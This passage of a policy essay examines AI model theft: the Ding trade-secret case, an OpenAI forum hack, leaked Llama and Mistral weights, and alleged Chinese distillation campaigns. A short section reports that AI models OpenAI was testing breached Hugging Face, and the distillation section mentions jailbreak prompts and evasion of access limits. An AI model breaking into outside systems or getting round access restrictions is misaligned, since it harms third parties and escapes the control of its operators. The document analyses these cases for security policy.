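Prosecutors charged Ding, a former Google engineer, with seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on all 14 after deliberating for three hours, Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reported. In the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, an FBI official said Ding had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government".

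The trial judge, Vince Chhabria, found that the evidence did not support the seven espionage convictions. He threw them out on 20 August and upheld the seven for theft, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Ding had finished uploading in April 2023, but the evidence that he hoped to work with Chinese state bodies came from that autumn. By then he had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", in words quoted by MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The judge sentenced him to a day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Ding is appealing.

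Prosecutors did not have to show that Beijing had directed Ding. Chhabria had ruled earlier, Courthouse News reported, that the espionage law requires only that a thief intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government. The acquittal does not prove that Ding had no such intent, because criminal courts demand a very high standard of proof. He had also applied to a Shanghai government talent programme, promising to help China reach international standards in computing power. But his conduct looks much less like an operation run by Chinese intelligence than like the market for stolen technology that Mattis describes, in which the state rewards people who bring technology home.

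On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Ding's company, the Chinese investment firm MiraclePlus and three related funds and partnerships. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) still described Ding as convicted of economic espionage, although the judge had overturned those convictions two months earlier.

### A staff forum and two leaked models

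In early 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work and copied details about the design of the company's technology. The New York Times revealed this in July 2024. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff and the board in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual and had taken no customer data.

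Aschenbrenner, who then worked at OpenAI, responded with a memo to the board arguing that the company was doing too little to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. The intrusion supported his view that a state could steal them, since a state could presumably do what one hacker had done, but it gave no evidence of whether any state was trying to.

Weights have leaked at least twice without any break-in. In February 2023 Meta offered its Llama model to researchers who applied for access, and within about a week someone had posted the weights on the message board 4chan. In January 2024 a model by the French company Mistral appeared on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Mistral's chief executive said it was an old model, leaked by an employee of a customer with early access.

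Meta and Mistral had given the model files to outsiders, so stronger security at their own data centres would not have prevented either leak. Any state could download the leaked models, just as anyone else could. The damage was limited because Meta released the next version of Llama publicly that July.

### An attack by models under test

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing breached Hugging Face. No foreign government, criminal gang or disloyal employee was behind the attack. RAND's attacker grades all describe people with a budget and an aim, so a threat model built on them has no obvious place for an attack by models that another company is testing.

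The company running such a test is better placed to prevent an attack than the victim is, because it supplies the model's computing power and decides which networks the model can reach. Companies use the same kind of control to limit what employees can open or send. They can't vet a model as they would an employee, because it has no nationality, debts or foreign relatives to investigate.

### Distillation on an industrial scale

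Most of the public accusations against Chinese companies concern distillation. In January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, claimed there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, but he did not describe the evidence (Fortune, 2025).

In February 2026, OpenAI told the House committee on China that DeepSeek's employees had found ways round its access restrictions to collect answers systematically. The same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, roughly 670 per account. According to LawAI, a legal research group, some of the requests included jailbreak prompts, messages written to get round a model's restrictions.

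The US government responded in April. On the 22nd the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill that would create a public list of offenders and authorise sanctions (Just Security, *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*). The next day Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, sent agencies a memo accusing foreign entities "principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns (AP, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*, 2026). He promised to share intelligence with American AI companies, but the memo imposed no sanctions.

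On 8 September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly sent requests through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hid where the requests came from, and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers to save money. Their software allegedly switched to another route if one closed.

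The agencies wrote that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". That is a much weaker charge than saying the government directed them, because a government can know about and welcome what its companies are doing without having planned it.

In the advisory, the agencies list 12 American models that they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but some of the dates do not fit. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. Neither could have helped to train the version of R1 that surprised Washington in January 2025. DeepSeek updated both R1 and V3 during 2025, which may explain part of the list, but GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 came out after the period the agencies give. The error suggests that nobody checked the list carefully against the agencies' account,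 though it does not show that DeepSeek did no distilling.

The agencies also group together different kinds of conduct. They say MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write and check its own software. This may have broken Anthropic's terms, but ordinary customers use the tool the same way, and it need not involve training a model on Claude's answers.

China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless and said that Washington was politicising a normal technical and commercial practice, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). In July, after similar accusations about Moonshot's Kimi K3, the ministry had denied that Chinese companies distilled American models and argued that companies in both countries commonly use the technique. Both statements could be true, but the second doesn't support the first.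 The denial, like Iraq's statement that its tubes were for rockets, is hardly evidence either way.

The ministry is right that distillation is common. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that Google distils its large Gemini models into the cheaper Flash versions, and that academics routinely distil commercial models for research. Kratsios himself called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of producing open models. The Chinese companies, by contrast, allegedly used false accounts, evaded blocks and built competing products against the terms of service. Calling the technique theft or an "attack" blurs this difference. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who works on open models, warned in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* that such language could make ordinary research look criminal.

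### How much of China's progress distillation explains

When China tested a hydrogen bomb earlier than expected in 1967, the FBI inferred that spies must have helped. Sacks's claim about R1 also followed a surprise, but the timing of R1 was less surprising than it seemed. Katrina Mulligan, an OpenAI executive, recalled in The Washington Times (2025) that before releasing its first reasoning model, the company told senior officials it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. DeepSeek caught up about five months later, as that forecast implied, though OpenAI had expected a different company to catch up first.

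The evidence is much better now than it was in 1967, because American companies can see the accounts and count the requests. There is good reason to believe that several Chinese companies distilled American models on a large scale. Measuring how much this helped them would require knowing how good their models would have been without it. The three agencies concluded from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation was the "critical core" of Chinese AI development, but scale only shows how much the companies wanted the data.

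Developers use distilled answers mostly in the last stages of training, when a small amount of good data can change a model a great deal. The quantity of data taken is therefore misleading on its own. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. If it also collected ten billion tokens from American models, these would make up less than 0.1% of the total but could still have a large effect. DeepSeek's paper on R1 reports that smaller models became much better at reasoning after training on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges, 20 times as many.

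In the same experiment, the smaller models improved but remained weaker than R1. Distillation can bring a company close to the model it copies, but the company needs something else to overtake that model. It also needs a strong model to start from, enough chips, and engineers who know which answers to collect.

The agencies called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the true cost of the distilled data. The fees for that data would hardly change the figure, since ten billion tokens at $15 per million cost $150,000. The agencies presumably meant the far larger sums that American companies had spent on the models DeepSeek copied. That is a fair point about who paid for the research, but it has little bearing on what DeepSeek's own work cost.

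Independent opinion is divided on how much distillation has helped Chinese companies. According to a reader's summary on Interconnects, his newsletter, Lambert thinks its effect is real but mixed, that DeepSeek's use of it was negligible, and that limits on chips would matter more than policing answers. Just Security published the opposing view, that China's apparent gains in efficiency "did not rest on engineering alone". That is probably correct, but much weaker than the agencies' claim of a "critical core". In November an unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

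The companies that disclosed the campaigns have interests too. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* argues that distillation undermines export controls, which the company supports. If critics cite a strong Chinese model as proof that the controls have failed, Anthropic can answer that the model got its strength from distilling Claude. Anthropic may be right, and it has the best view of its own accounts, but outsiders can't check how it decided which ones were fraudulent.

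Kevin Xu, who writes about Chinese technology, offers a testable explanation in Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*. He argues that independent companies distil because they lack good data, while laboratories inside large technology companies can use data from the rest of the business. He noted at the time that Anthropic had not accused any of the large companies. The September advisory has since named Alibaba, but large companies may still depend on distillation less than independent ones.

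If Xu is right, blocking distillation should slow independent companies such as Moonshot and MiniMax more than it slows Alibaba. If distillation matters little, the gap between them and Alibaba should stay about the same. The November controls on renting chips abroad complicate the comparison, because they may also hurt smaller companies more. An analyst would have to compare companies with similar access to chips, or look at the months before the controls took effect.

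### The five checks on the theft threat model

The usual claim is that a hostile state, especially China, will steal the weights of a leading model. Most people who make this claim give no date. AI 2027 is an exception, but its scenario sets the theft in early 2027, which is still in the future.

The claim is partly right. Chinese companies evidently want what American models can do, and some will break rules to get it. But the methods in the public record mostly differ from those the claim describes. Ding copied documents to start a business, OpenAI thought the hacker who broke into its forum was acting alone, and the people who leaked Llama and Mistral's model made the weights public. RAND's 2024 list of attack methods was much better than the popular version of the claim because it included distillation, stolen login details and recruited employees. A company that had prepared for the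 whole list would have been ready for most of these cases, while one that had worried only about a state copying its weights would have missed nearly all of them.

The rival explanation for distillation is commercial. Companies everywhere copy successful competitors when it is cheap, and a Chinese company would have reason to distil Claude even if its government had no interest in AI. Repeated campaigns by several companies fit this explanation as well as they fit a national plan. Evidence that a ministry ordered the campaigns, or that a state agency collected the answers and shared them among the six companies, would fit a national plan better.

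The lack of public reports of stolen weights is weak evidence that none have been stolen. If companies noticed half of all thefts and admitted half of those they noticed, three in four would stay secret, so the lack of reports should only slightly lower the estimated probability that a theft has happened. OpenAI kept the forum intrusion from the public for more than a year. The National Security Agency might learn of a theft from intercepted messages and have good reason not to reveal the interception.

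Companies' incentives also distort the public record. A company that reports distillation looks like a victim with a valuable product and may gain the government's help against its competitors, while one that reports stolen weights looks careless and may lose customers and investors. The record would therefore show much more distillation than weight theft even if both were common. But a thief who used stolen weights in a public product would risk exposure, because a copied model tends to make the same odd mistakes as the original. Years of testing Chinese models have not turned up a copy of a leading American one, which is modest evidence that Chinese companies have not released one, but this testing cannot detect a copy that an intelligence agency keeps for itself.

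The harm from detection errors depends on how the company responds. The three agencies advise companies to change their answers subtly when they suspect distillation, to make the data less useful. Suppose a developer has three million accounts, 24,000 of them fraudulent, and a detector that catches 90% of the fraudulent ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag about 21,600 fraudulent accounts and 29,800 honest customers, and those customers will get worse answers without knowing why. Blocking an account and letting the customer appeal would do less harm, although it would also alert distillers that they need to move to another account.

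If officials underestimate distillation, American companies lose part of their lead and pay for research that competitors use for free. If officials overestimate it, the harm is less obvious. They may stop asking how Chinese engineers achieved what they did, much as the FBI did with Chinese physicists in 1967. They may also expect Chinese progress to stop once American companies close the accounts, and be surprised again when it doesn't.

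### Screening by nationality or limiting everyone's access

In June 2024 the Financial Times reported that Google, OpenAI and other American technology companies were vetting staff and recruits more strictly because they feared Chinese espionage. Vetting can mean checking everyone for undeclared jobs and unexplained payments, or looking harder at people from China. American employment law generally forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, but outsiders can't easily see when a company is more suspicious of some people than others.

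Ding stood out because he uploaded confidential files for a year and ran a company while working for Google. Checks on uploads and outside jobs could have caught him without anyone considering his nationality. His case is the best argument for looking harder at Chinese nationals, since he was one and planned to use what he took in China. But his nationality would have put him in a very large group. By one count, researchers who earned their first degree in China made up more than a third of the leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022.

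Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, of whom 1,000 are Chinese nationals, and that one in 1,000 of the Chinese nationals will steal secrets, compared with one in 5,000 of the others. The company should expect 1.8 thieves, one of them a Chinese national. Screening Chinese nationals would stop 28% of the thefts if it caught half of the thieves in that group and 56% if it caught all of them, and it would put 999 innocent people under suspicion. Limits on access that stopped half of all thieves, regardless of nationality, would prevent 50%. These rates are invented, and nobody has shown that Chinese nationals are five times as likely to steal, as the example assumes.

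The public cases point the same way.

| Case | Extra screening of Chinese nationals | Limits on access for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Ding, 2022–23 | Might have helped | Would probably have stopped or exposed the uploads |
| OpenAI's forum, 2023 | No use, since the hacker was an outsider | Would have left less for the hacker to read |
| Llama, 2023 | No use, since Meta had sent the weights to outsiders | Would have helped only if Meta had kept the weights on its own servers |
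| Mistral's model, 2024 | No use, since the leaker worked for a customer | Would have helped only if Mistral had kept the weights on its own servers |
| Distillation campaigns | No use, since the distillers were customers | Little use, though limits on each customer's requests would help |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | No use, since the intruders were AI models | Could have helped if OpenAI had applied similar limits to models under test |

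A defender of screening could rightly answer that the table leaves out the spies nobody caught, and that a trained agent would avoid Ding's clumsy uploads. According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, Chhabria thought the evidence showed the theft was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". But a professional intelligence service also has more choice about whom to recruit. If it learns that a company watches its Chinese employees closely, it can approach someone else, as China's services did with Shriver and Mallory.

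Limits on access slow down everyone's work, and a company that hides its projects from most of its researchers may lose some of the conversations that produce new ideas. OpenAI accepted some of these drawbacks. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that, after DeepSeek's success, the company had restricted how many employees could see sensitive projects and kept some of its technology on computers without an internet connection.

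Companies can't ignore nationality, because export law may require a licence before a foreign employee sees controlled technology. A company can check which licences it needs without treating the employee as a suspect. It can also ask every employee, American or not, to declare outside jobs, company ownership and foreign funding, and check the answers of those with access to the most valuable files. Such a check could have revealed that Ding was chief executive of a Chinese company and was looking for investors while he worked at Google.
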